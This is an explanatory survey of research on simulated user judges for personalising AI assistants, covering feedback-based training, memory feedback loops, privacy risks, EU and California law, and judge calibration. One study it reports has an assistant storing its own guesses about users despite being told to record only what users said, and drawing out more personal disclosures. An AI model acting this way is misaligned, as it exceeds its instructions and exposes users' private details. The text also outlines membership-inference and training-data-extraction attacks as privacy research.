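Liu and colleagues took requests where the user had complained about the first answer and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each. It wrote one from the request alone and the other after also reading the first answer and the user's feedback. A reward model then compared the two, either with or without seeing the feedback. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the answer based on feedback.

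| Source of the conversations | Reward model sees only the request | Reward model also sees the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 19% | 48% |
| WildChat | 9% | 44% |

The answers were the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the information the reward model had. For example, one user asked for a plot and then for a label on its y-axis. Judged against the original request alone, the label is an unrequested extra. A judge that scores candidates before the user replies always lacks the follow-up, as the reward model did in the first column.

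Even when the reward model was given the feedback, it slightly preferred the fresh answers. Rewriting a weak answer may produce a worse result than starting again. The software that detected complaints also made many mistakes, so some of what it labeled as feedback may not have been feedback.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on each kind of answer. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on feedback-based answers gave higher scores in three of four comparisons and nearly the same score in the fourth. On the longer and harder requests of WildBench, it gave lower scores in all four. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks. The WildBench result might reflect a real drawback of learning from feedback, such as a habit of adding things nobody asked for, but a judge that can't see users' complaints might also have undervalued what the models had learned.

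Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this second possibility in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They looked for cases in which one response fixed the user's complaint and the other didn't, so that the judge had a right answer to find.

To create artificial cases, the researchers took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model insert four kinds of errors. For example, it removed the condition from a command that should delete only inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. The same model and a much smaller one then each revised each faulty answer twice, once with a short complaint from a simulated user and once without. For the real cases, the researchers used 1,000 complaints from actual conversations. A third model checked which revisions had fixed the problem.

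Feedback clearly helped the revisions. In the real cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, went from 26% to 53%. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the cases where only the revision based on feedback had worked:

| Model that revised the answer | Artificial errors: judge chose the fixed answer | Real complaints: judge chose the fixed answer |
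|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% of 205 | 34.0% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% of 574 | 54.0% of 274 |

When an inserted error was the only difference between an original answer and its copy, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. After a revision, the two answers differ in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often than substance. The judge seems to have rewarded the improved style and missed the error.

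Models acting as judges also tended to overlook faults that they had failed to repair as writers. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time for faults it had needed the complaint to fix. This is discouraging for training because the user's feedback is most valuable for faults the model can't find alone, and a similar judge is most likely to miss those same faults.

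The results for real complaints are less reliable than those for artificial errors. The model's labels for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed with human annotators' labels at a kappa of 0.81 for the artificial errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge, preferred Gemini 3 Flash's feedback-based revision in 32.5% of all the real cases, and in 34.0% of those where, according to the labels, only that revision had fixed the complaint. The labelled fix made almost no difference to the judge's choice, so either the judge couldn't detect it or the labels often marked a fix that wasn't there.

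Neither study gave its judge a profile. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered out personal complaints, such as a user saying that a pasta recipe should have been vegan, and kept the 48% that should apply to anyone who asks the same question. A profile that includes "is vegan" would help a judge catch the recipe problem, but not a missing condition in a database command. These experiments therefore measure how well generic judges recognise general improvements, and a simulated judge with a profile might do better on the complaints that were filtered out. Testing this would require keeping the personal complaints and giving the judge a profile written before the user made them.

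### What survives without the user

An assistant can still improve a great deal when trained on an imperfect judge's ratings. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the user and to rate the assistant's last response from 1 to 5 before writing each message. They then trained a small assistant to earn high ratings from this simulated user. The share of requirements it met on WildBench rose from 28.8% to 41.4%.

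The simulator's ratings were not very accurate. On a separate set of 909 conversations, its scores had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings. The correlation was only 0.24 for an untrained simulator of the same size, yet an assistant trained on that simulator's ratings met 40.5% of requirements, almost as many as the assistant trained on the more accurate ratings. Accuracy made little difference here, probably because WildBench checks whether a response meets objective requirements of the task. The simulators also had no profiles of individuals. The experiment suggests that assistants can still learn basic instruction following when a simulator replaces real users, but it provides little evidence about whether they learn one person's tastes.

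Some evidence about tastes also comes from real people. *FSPO* (2025) trained a model on synthetic preferences to adapt to a new user from a few examples of what that user likes. In a test with 11 questions and 50 people who had supplied their own preferences, participants preferred its responses to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on a diverse set of viewpoints 72% of the time. An automated evaluation had given it a win rate of 82.6%. The two tests used different users and questions, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much simulation overstates the method's performance, but the participants still preferred its responses well over half the time.

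### When the assistant's responses become the next history

So far the history has been a fixed record of what the user did. Once an assistant adapts to a profile, its own responses become part of the record from which a model writes the next profile:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t, p_t), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t \cup \{(x_t, y_t, v_t)\}, \qquad p_{t+1} = f(H_{t+1})$$

At step $t$, the assistant $\pi$ answers request $x_t$ using profile $p_t$, and $v_t$ is whatever the user does next, including nothing.

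Suppose the applicant's first profile wrongly says "prefers brief writing" because of that one half-page limit. Her assistant now drafts only short letters, so she never sees a longer one that she might prefer. The short letters are good enough, and she sends the next five. Her history now contains six short letters and no complaints, which could make a model that summarises it more confident in the profile. But the five new letters are short because of the original mistake, so they are not independent evidence that she prefers brief writing.

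She could break the cycle by complaining, but only if she noticed that something was missing. Some methods make this worse by counting silence as approval. CIPHER, for example, treats an unedited draft as confirmation of the preference it was based on. Training would also make the mistake harder to undo, because deleting a line from the profile doesn't remove what the assistant has already learned from it.

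*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which an assistant's picture of the user shapes its responses, and these shape what the user asks for next. It points out that stored memories can be enough to produce this cycle without any training. It also warns that someone who reviews single replies without the history behind them could miss how the assistant keeps reusing an old assumption. The paper presents all of this as argument.

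*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 played 300 users with characteristics taken from US census records, and each user had 80 sessions with an assistant. The assistant could read its notes from earlier sessions in one condition but not in the other.

In the first session, when there were no notes to read, users stated personal facts in about 14% of their messages in both conditions. The rates were also similar in the opening messages of later sessions. Only after the assistant had responded did they differ, with users stating such facts in 18.5% of their messages if the assistant had its notes and 12.1% if it didn't. This suggests that the assistant's responses caused the gap. In more than a third of them, the assistant brought up something from an earlier session, and users often confirmed it.

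Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the effect builds on itself by continuing the conversations for ten more sessions and removing all mentions of certain characteristics from the assistant's responses. Users then revealed 37 of every 1,000 of these characteristics for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 that the researchers left alone. The drop was 2.3 times as large as it would have been if each mention had affected only the user's next message. One mention therefore seems to make later ones more likely, as expected in a loop.

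Wrong guesses could persist in the same way. Users often let a wrong guess pass, and the assistant then recorded it and inferred it again later. Its notes included some of its own guesses even though it was told to record only what the user had said. This closely resembles the applicant's case but wasn't typical, because few of the facts the assistant brought up from earlier sessions were wrong.

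The experiment covers facts such as occupation and household size, and its results may not hold for preferences such as a taste for short letters. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. In a pilot with eight people, the assistant inferred more characteristics for the first time with its memory on than with it off for every participant. This fits the simulation results, but the pilot was very small.

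The two-user pilot by Sun and colleagues offers weaker support. Nine of the twelve models added inferences at a roughly steady rate over eight rounds, and the five that added them fastest later removed at most 5% of them. Two others replaced most of their notes, so models don't always accumulate inferences.

None of these experiments tracks the loop through training. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from letting a deployed assistant learn continually from its own conversations, which would make the loop possible. They couldn't have observed it in their own experiments, because the users' conversations with ChatGPT took place before any RLHI profile existed.

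## What does building the profile cost in privacy?

A simulated judge needs little more than the applicant's preference for short, concrete drafts to choose between two cover letters. But the conversations that show this preference may also include why she left her last job and what medication she takes. A system that builds a profile from those conversations has to process all of these details, and may store some of them for longer than she expects.

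### From the message to the weights

Suppose the applicant writes, "I was off work with depression for a year. Make the letter shorter and leave that out." The table shows what happens to this message in a system that trains an assistant with a simulated judge.

| Form | What it might contain | Who can see it | If she deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Her exact words | She and the company that runs the assistant | It leaves her chat list, but copies last as long as the company keeps them |
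| Profile or memory | "Prefers short letters", "has had depression" | The company, and she too if it has a memory page | It may remain |
| Judge's prompt | The profile, her new request, the drafts and perhaps her past choices | Whoever runs the judge, which may be another company | Any log remains until its operator deletes it |
| Training set | A request, two responses, a label and perhaps the profile | The developers and anyone they share it with | It remains unless someone traces it back to the chat |
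| Weights | Small changes to a very large set of numbers | Nobody can read her data there directly, but it may affect the output | They stay the same until someone retrains or replaces the model |

How long each copy lasts depends mostly on the company's own rules. The second row means a user may have to delete the same fact in two places.

The judge's prompt can expose more about the user than the profile does when it includes past choices, because each one contains the request as the user typed it and both responses. But past choices helped a strong judge more than a written description did.

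An outsider can sometimes learn what a model was trained on, even though its weights don't store messages as a database does. A *membership inference attack* tests whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model finds it unusually probable. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks have mostly done no better than guessing on the huge datasets used for pre-training. They work much better on fine-tuning data, because the datasets are smaller and the model often sees each example several times. Researchers have shown that preference data used for DPO is vulnerable too.

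Someone must already have the record to run this attack, so it would mainly confirm that the applicant's letter was used for training. *Training data extraction* is more serious because it recovers the text itself. DPO trains a model to produce the chosen response, and the profile is only part of the input. So details that the response repeats, as in "given your history of depression", are probably at greater risk than details that appear only in the profile.

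Past examples in a prompt are also vulnerable to membership attacks. According to Du and colleagues, these attacks are highly effective because there are only a few examples and each has a large effect on the output. However, an attacker would have to query the judge, and a company that uses one only for training has no reason to give the public access.

### What a model can infer from ordinary text

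Researchers were predicting authors' traits from their writing long before language models. The current concern about language models goes back to Staab and colleagues (2023), who showed that a general-purpose model could perform *attribute inference*, working out attributes such as location, age, income and sex from text that didn't state them.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) adapted that method to whole conversations. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4. They told Claude to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript without the profile, looked for evidence of 21 attributes, and made up to three ranked guesses about each attribute for which it found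 any.

It found evidence for nine attributes per conversation on average. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The average conversation therefore exposed about 7 of the 21 attributes on the first guess, or 8.5 if any of the three guesses counts. In the most extreme conversation, these figures were 11 and 15. That transcript pointed to a 43-year-old woman in a medical job who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had recently stopped seeing a counsellor.

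Counting the model as correct when any of its three guesses is right is lenient. The survey's measure of distress has only three levels, so three different guesses are bound to include the right one. The model's first guess was right only 64.8% of the time, and some first guesses are easy, since people who describe their distress to a chatbot often have a mental health condition.

To check whether the synthetic conversations were realistic, Wang, Keedy and colleagues ran the same model on transcripts of real counselling sessions. It found evidence for almost the same number of attributes, 9.1 on average, but different ones. The severity of a person's depression came up in 86% of the synthetic conversations and 27% of the real ones. The figures were 47% and 88% for age, and 25% and 86% for sex. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates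 how much they reveal about personal details such as age and sex.

Keeping conversations short would give little protection, because length was only weakly related to the number of attributes exposed (correlation 0.20). Most chats about cover letters will reveal less about health than these did, and more about work. But a model that reads them to learn the applicant's preferences for her letters could make the same kinds of inferences.

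### What ends up in stored memories

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries in their study against GDPR definitions. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing *special-category* data, which covers health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other protected subjects. About 91% of participants had personal data in their entries, 54% had special-category data, and 35% had health information. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information.

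These labels are approximate, since the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The 28% figure also underestimates how many entries are legally personal data, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person. On a plain reading, that includes "prefers short answers" when a company stores it under someone's account. The figure is better understood as the share of entries that look personal on their own.

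Because ChatGPT saved memories selectively, it left out some sensitive material. When Dash and colleagues had open models write memories for messages that ChatGPT had mostly skipped, the share of memories with sensitive content rose to between 32% and 35%.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analysed a larger and more international set of 12,112 memories from 766 users, using GPT-5 to label them. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Names appeared in 14.6% and locations in 4.2%. Only 84 memories (0.7%) were labelled "highly sensitive", a category that included addiction, immigration status and domestic violence. That is far below the 7% above, but the category is much narrower. Two memories contained working credentials, one of them a database username and password, and 23 recorded medical details such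 as drug names and doses.

Memories can be more revealing together than separately. A home city alone doesn't identify someone, but it might when combined with an employer and a spouse's first name. Of the 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. Nobody tested these ratings by trying to identify the users, and Garimella presents the analysis as a first pass that needs manual checking. The whole analysis took a few hours and cost under $10 in model use, which suggests that someone with access to the files could search them for sensitive facts quickly and cheaply.

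More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, such as children, former partners and colleagues. These people never agreed to be included and probably don't know that they are. A judge's profile could easily identify other people too, because the applicant's preference for formal letters may be stored as a note about her manager's temper.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

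People seem fairly comfortable with such inferences. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 ChatGPT users rated their comfort with 215 inferences at an average of 4.0 out of 5. Afterwards, they rated their own feelings, averaging 4.3 for "interested" and 1.7 for "upset". Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, giving these an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences that didn't. One participant agreed with an inference that she might be socially isolated but hadn't expected the system to work it out from her chats.

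Participants found 22 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 accurate but uncomfortable. The 15 accurate ones concerned matters such as gender identity and unpublished research. Participants also considered 23 accurate inferences useless for the system to know, and many disliked the system drawing conclusions about them from text they had supplied for a task.

Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. The survey didn't ask about training a model. A simulated judge run by the platform is closest to the first case, but some participants might have felt differently about a profile that permanently changes a model. One said that changing how the assistant talks to her, which is the purpose of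 this kind of training, is "when it gets creepy".

People are probably less relaxed about such inferences than this sample suggests. The sample was small, American and very familiar with AI, and everyone in it was willing to upload their ChatGPT history to a research tool. People who would find the inferences distressing would be less likely to take part.

People are also poor at anticipating what a model can infer. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 US adults read short texts that each revealed one of eight attributes to a language model, and rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute. They recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%). Only 8% got all four of their texts right, and frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

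This weakens the argument that users accept the loss of privacy when they choose to type something. The applicant knows she told her assistant about a gap in her CV, but she may not realise that her other messages suggest the reason for it.

### What European law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Its examples include predicting someone's "personal preferences", so the user profile given to a simulated judge fits the definition even if it records only that the user prefers short letters. Profiling is legal but must follow the regulation's general rules, which are easier to apply to a written profile than to a trained model.

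**Accuracy.** A company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for its purpose. If the applicant points out that "prefers brief writing" came from one employer's half-page limit, the company should correct the profile. It is less clear what accuracy means for an inference stored as "60% likely", because that estimate may have been reasonable even if the inference turns out to be wrong. Correcting the profile does not change the training set. If a judge used the wrong profile to label 200 preference pairs and the company can still link them to her, there is a good case that the rule covers those labels too.

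The principle of **purpose limitation** requires a company to collect data for specified and explicit purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones. The applicant wrote her messages to get a cover letter. Training an assistant to satisfy a prediction of her taste is a different purpose, so the company has to state it from the start, show that it is compatible with the original one, or find another legal ground such as her consent. It is debatable whether a general permission to "improve" services covers a judge that makes choices on a user's behalf.

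**Access.** Under the same regulation, people in the European Union have the right to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them, with some limits to protect the rights of others. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right to get their ChatGPT records, which included their conversations and their ratings of responses. If a company also kept a judge's profile of a user or the judge's scores under her account, these would be personal data too, and she could ask for them. She would have to know or suspect that they existed to notice if they were missing from her copy.

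If the company relies on its "legitimate interests" to justify the profiling, the user can object for reasons relating to her situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. A successful objection or a withdrawal of consent clearly stops the company from using her profile to score new responses, but the regulation dates from 2016 and has no specific rule for a model that the company has already trained.

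Much therefore depends on whether the weights are personal data. If thousands of users' choices have made a shared assistant slightly more concise, it is hard to argue that the change relates to the applicant in particular. A small set of weights trained only on her choices and stored under her account relates to her much more clearly. It is also easier to delete, so a fully personal model may be better for privacy in this respect than adding her data to a shared one.

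### How California treats inferences

California's legal definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences drawn from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, a formal opinion from the state's attorney general, Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded that people have a right to see such inferences even when the company generated them itself. The opinion doesn't bind the courts.

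An inference counts if the company both drew it from the kinds of information the law lists, which include online activity and employment, and uses it to build a profile. Working out a full postal code to deliver a parcel, and then deleting it, doesn't count. A note such as "Prefers short, concrete drafts" almost certainly would. The company can keep the algorithm behind the inference secret, but it can't refuse a request just by calling everything a trade secret.

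The right to delete may be narrower than the right to know. Bonta and Lee emphasise that people can see information collected *about* them, whether or not it was collected *from* them. But they describe the right to delete as covering information that a business collects from a person. On that wording, the applicant could make a company show her its inference that she has had depression and delete the message behind it, but she would have no clear right to have the inference deleted. Bonta and Lee don't address this question. Since 2023 she has also had a right to request corrections, but that doesn't help if the inference is true.

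AB 1008, a 2024 California bill, specifies that personal information can exist in various formats, including AI systems that can output it. A model that could be made to reveal the applicant's diagnosis would therefore contain personal information, but one that had only learned to write shorter letters probably wouldn't, even if her data had contributed to the change.

Two other California rules affect whether a company may use a profile for training. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) allow a company to use personal information only for purposes that the person would reasonably expect or that are compatible with the context in which the company collected it. Monteiro's participants had a similar concern, and the surveys suggest that many people don't expect such inferences at all.

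California also requires a formal risk assessment for some kinds of training. According to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, these include training a system to make significant decisions about people, or to identify or profile them from physical or biological features. Training a judge to pick between drafts of a letter would probably fall into neither group. But processing sensitive data can also trigger an assessment, so a profile that mentions depression might require one even though a profile that covers only preferred length and tone would not.

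### What protections cost the judge

A privacy protection is only useful here if the judge still works with it in place. The studies of privacy tools didn't test whether it does, but the experiments on judges described earlier allow rough estimates.

| Protection | Closest evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Use no profile | A trained reward model did 0.5 to 0.7 points worse without profiles. P-GenRM, which uses each person's history, beat a shared model of its size by 2 to 5.5 points |
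| Give the judge a written profile instead of past choices | A 70B judge did 4 points worse on PRISM and 8 on Chatbot Arena |
| Use a smaller judge that could run on the user's own computer | With a profile and past choices, an 8B judge scored 61.6% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 62.0% for a 70B judge |
| Delete some past choices | A prompted judge lost about 0.8 points for each choice removed |
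| Rewrite messages before sending them | Tested on the similarity of responses, not on a judge |
| Let users review the profile | Checking made attributes more acceptable to annotators, with no test of prediction |

The first row, using no profile, matters most to a developer deciding whether to build profiles at all. Personal history brings modest gains even on the contested pairs in that benchmark, and the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

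Replacing past choices with a short description removes most of the raw text, but it also erased the 70B judge's entire gain from the history. The stronger o3 improved slightly with a profile it wrote itself, but barely more than with demographics, so it is unclear how much detail a profile needs.

A more promising approach is to drop only the attributes that don't matter for the request, since judges tend to treat too many as relevant. A filter that kept the applicant's depression out of a prompt about a thank-you note would protect her privacy and remove a distraction. However, the filter that Zhang and colleagues trained missed about a third of the relevant attributes.

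**Local processing.** The 8B and 70B judges differed little in accuracy, so running the judge on the user's own computer may not reduce accuracy much, though the results are too imprecise to rule out a real loss. Much smaller models are less promising, since a 3B judge with the user's history did little better than guessing on PRISM.

A local judge also protects only some of the applicant's privacy. If she uses a cloud assistant, the company already has her messages, so the local judge keeps only the profile private. Training a shared assistant also requires her computer to send back data, such as labels for pairs of responses. Those labels reveal her taste even without the reasons for it.

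Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what an assistant might remember from a message and suggests a less personal version. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. They tested it on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated 94% to 100% of the rewrites as revealing less about the user than the original, depending on the version of the tool. Two researchers judged 87% to 91% of the rewrites to be as useful as the originals.

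Revealing less is a much weaker standard than revealing nothing. A company that receives a question about quitting cannabis from the applicant's account can still guess why she asked. In the stricter test by Wang, Taft and colleagues, a rewrite succeeded only if a model could no longer infer the attribute. ChatGPT succeeded on 50% of texts and participants on 28%, although both knew which attribute to hide. A tool designed to remove explicit identifiers succeeded on 24% at best.

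Participants most often paraphrased, which worked less well than removing or generalising the revealing detail. For example, changing "MBA" to "my degree" hid the type of degree, while rewording the rest of the sentence did not.

Rewriting messages can make them less useful to a judge, depending on what the rewrite removes. Turning the applicant's message about depression into "How can a cover letter handle a gap in employment?" removes nothing about her taste. But "I can't stand gushing letters, cut this down" might become "How can this letter be shortened?", which removes the reason for her choice. A tool that removes personal statements will tend to remove stated preferences too, unless its designers make an exception for them.

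**Deletion and noise.** Deleting a past choice costs a prompted judge little, and takes effect as soon as the choice leaves the prompt. Removing its influence from a trained model is harder, which is one reason to limit that influence during training. *Differential privacy* does this by adding noise. A training procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

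$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Suppose $S$ is the set of models that would write short letters for the applicant, and training without her data produces a model in $S$ 20% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, adding her data can raise that probability to at most $e^{0.5} \times 20\%$, or about 33%.

The guarantee therefore limits how much the model can learn about her taste as well as her secrets. This makes differentially private fine-tuning a poor fit for a model meant to learn one person's preferences, but reasonable for a shared judge that gets its personal information from the prompt. Du and colleagues report that it can make models less useful. It also does not protect a profile in the prompt.

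**User review.** Letting people correct their profiles is the only protection that could plausibly make a judge more accurate. More than half of the clearly uncomfortable inferences in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were also inaccurate, and the researchers argue that removing such inferences would improve both privacy and personalisation. They didn't compare responses before and after corrections to test this.

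Deleting an accurate but uncomfortable inference trades some of the judge's accuracy for privacy, though often only a little. The applicant can delete "has had depression" without affecting how well a judge predicts the length of letter she wants, but the judge's predictions might be worse if she later asks for advice about returning to work. A profile with hundreds of entries would also be tedious to review. Participants wanted to see the messages behind each inference before deciding what to do with it, so a system that offers review has to keep a link to those messages. If the applicant deletes the chat but the inference remains, she loses the evidence she would need to challenge it.

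## When should the system ask the user instead of the judge?

Users can correct a profile only if they look at it, and they never see most of a judge's verdicts. A system can ask the user to make some of those choices instead. It might ask when the judge is unsure, when an answer would be worth the interruption, or at random, to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Abstaining when the judge is unsure

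A judge *abstains* when it gives no verdict because its confidence is below some threshold. In an early test of this, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave four models a description of a person and two responses, and asked each model which response the person would prefer and how certain it was, from 1 to 100. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets. That average includes 95% on a set of Reddit posts where one response openly matched the description. GPT-4 scored 59% on reactions to upsetting news articles.

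The researchers blame persona sparsity for much of the error. GPT-4 did much better when it gave a certainty of 80 or more, but it rarely did so on the harder datasets:

| Dataset | Cases with certainty of 80 or more | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| Opinion survey | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Reactions to news | 4 of 506 cases | 4 out of 4 | 59% |

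With this threshold, a system would have to ask PRISM users about 88% of the pairs or leave those pairs without a verdict. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was no more accurate on the survey when it was confident than when it wasn't.

In a further experiment, when the description contained only the person's religion, the number of GPT-4's confident survey predictions fell from 480 to 10, as it should. On PRISM it fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those were still right. Dong and colleagues explain that in many PRISM pairs one response was plainly better, regardless of the user. A judge that abstains when unsure may therefore mostly keep pairs it can judge without a profile. Training an assistant on those pairs would teach it general quality but little about the applicant's taste.

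These descriptions all consisted of survey answers, demographics, self-descriptions and similar data, rather than an assistant's inferences from its user's chats. The difference matters because a judge has good reason to be unsure when a profile is true but sparse, whereas a false line such as "prefers brief writing" can make it confident when it shouldn't be. Abstention therefore protects against missing information much better than against wrong information, which someone has to catch by checking the profile itself.

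### Can stated confidence be trusted?

Later studies found large differences between models. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured how often a judge was more confident in a correct verdict than in an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. The confidence that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, stated in words scored 48% to 50% on three benchmarks, so it was useless for choosing when to abstain. The probability that the same model assigned to its answer scored 66% to 73%.

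*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on pairs in which one response was objectively correct. It measured *expected calibration error*, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The error was 39 points for GPT-4o and 12 for the best model, Qwen3-235B. Newer models can do well on factual questions and puzzles. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, far better than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. But five of the 15 models scored worse than that.

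Those tests have right answers, unlike questions about a person's taste. The closest test to a simulated judge is in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026). Models saw between 3 and 72 of a person's past likes and dislikes on a Luxembourgish news site, then predicted that person's reaction to another comment.

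| Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's past share of likes | 59.0% | 6.4 points | 66% | 63% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 20.0 points | 75% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.6 points | 78% | 66% |

Without fine-tuning, the model did worse than a rule that ignored the comment, and it was almost as confident when wrong as when right. Fine-tuning on other people's reactions fixed most of this, which is encouraging because it needs no extra labels from the person being predicted. However, the models were small, and liking a comment is simpler than choosing a cover letter.

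A well-calibrated judge can still be unsure what a user prefers. The personalised reward model in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reduced calibration error on PRISM from 8.4 to 2.7 points. But its Brier score was 0.224, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%, because it was uncertain about most pairs.

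The judge's confidence may also reflect how clear-cut a choice is for people in general. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of the researchers independently made the same comparisons. They agreed on 55% of the comparisons where the judge, GPT-6 Luna, was least confident, and on 82% of those where it was most confident.

### Setting the threshold from real choices

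A threshold of 80 is arbitrary, so Badshah and colleagues choose one by checking the judge against real choices. Their method shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities, which reduces the effect of a habit of favouring whichever response comes first. It then accepts as many verdicts as possible, as long as the accepted ones satisfy

$$\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} (e_i - \alpha) \le -1$$

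Here $e_i$ is 1 if verdict $i$ was wrong and 0 if it was right, and $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will tolerate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each correct verdict contributes −0.1 and each wrong one +0.9. Ten correct verdicts are enough if there are no mistakes, but a single mistake raises the requirement to 19 correct ones. In tests on general human preferences, the error rate among accepted verdicts was just under the 10% target.

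The applicant's seven choices could never satisfy this condition, since seven correct verdicts add up to only −0.7, so the system would have to abstain every time. A developer could pool choices from many users, but then the 10% would be an average over those users, and the judge might be wrong about the applicant far more often. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so it can fail when tastes change.

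Before asking the user, the system can send uncertain cases from a cheap judge to a stronger one, as *Trust or Escalate* (2024) does. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed over 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of cases. However, a stronger model won't help if the profile lacks a relevant fact that only the user can supply.

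Some users will need more questions than others. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, annotators who often answered "neutral" were harder to simulate, most clearly when they judged helpfulness. This habit was fairly stable across the two tasks (correlation 0.73), although only ten people did both. A system could detect this habit early and rely less on the judge for those users.

### When is a question worth asking?

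Low confidence alone is a poor reason to interrupt someone, because the choice may not matter. Decision theorists worked out a better rule in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let $b$ be the system's current beliefs about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ the expected value of the best choice given those beliefs. If $b_a$ is what the system would believe after hearing answer $a$ to question $q$, the value of the question is

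$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,V(b_a) - V(b)$$

The system should ask only if this exceeds $c$, the cost of interrupting.

Suppose the judge assigns a 60% probability that the applicant wants the short letter, and that giving her the right letter is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Choosing the short letter without asking is worth 0.6 on average. If she would answer reliably, asking raises this to 1, a gain of 0.4. If the inconvenience of asking subtracts 0.1, the system should ask. If the probability were 95%, the gain would be only 0.05, so the system should choose without asking.

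A question can also be informative without being useful. Suppose the judge is 90% sure about the short letter, and learning the employer's size would change this to 85% or 95%. The system would choose the short letter in both cases, so it gains nothing by asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that ask whatever reduces uncertainty most.

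By the same arithmetic, a judge used in training gains more from questions about the profile than from questions about single pairs. Suppose "prefers brief writing" has a 60% chance of being true and decides the judge's verdict on 200 pairs. Asking the user about one pair adds 0.4 correct labels on average. Asking about the profile line adds 80, if she can answer accurately. PRISM participants' stated priorities predicted their choices poorly, so asking her to choose between a short and a long draft would be safer than asking whether she values brevity.

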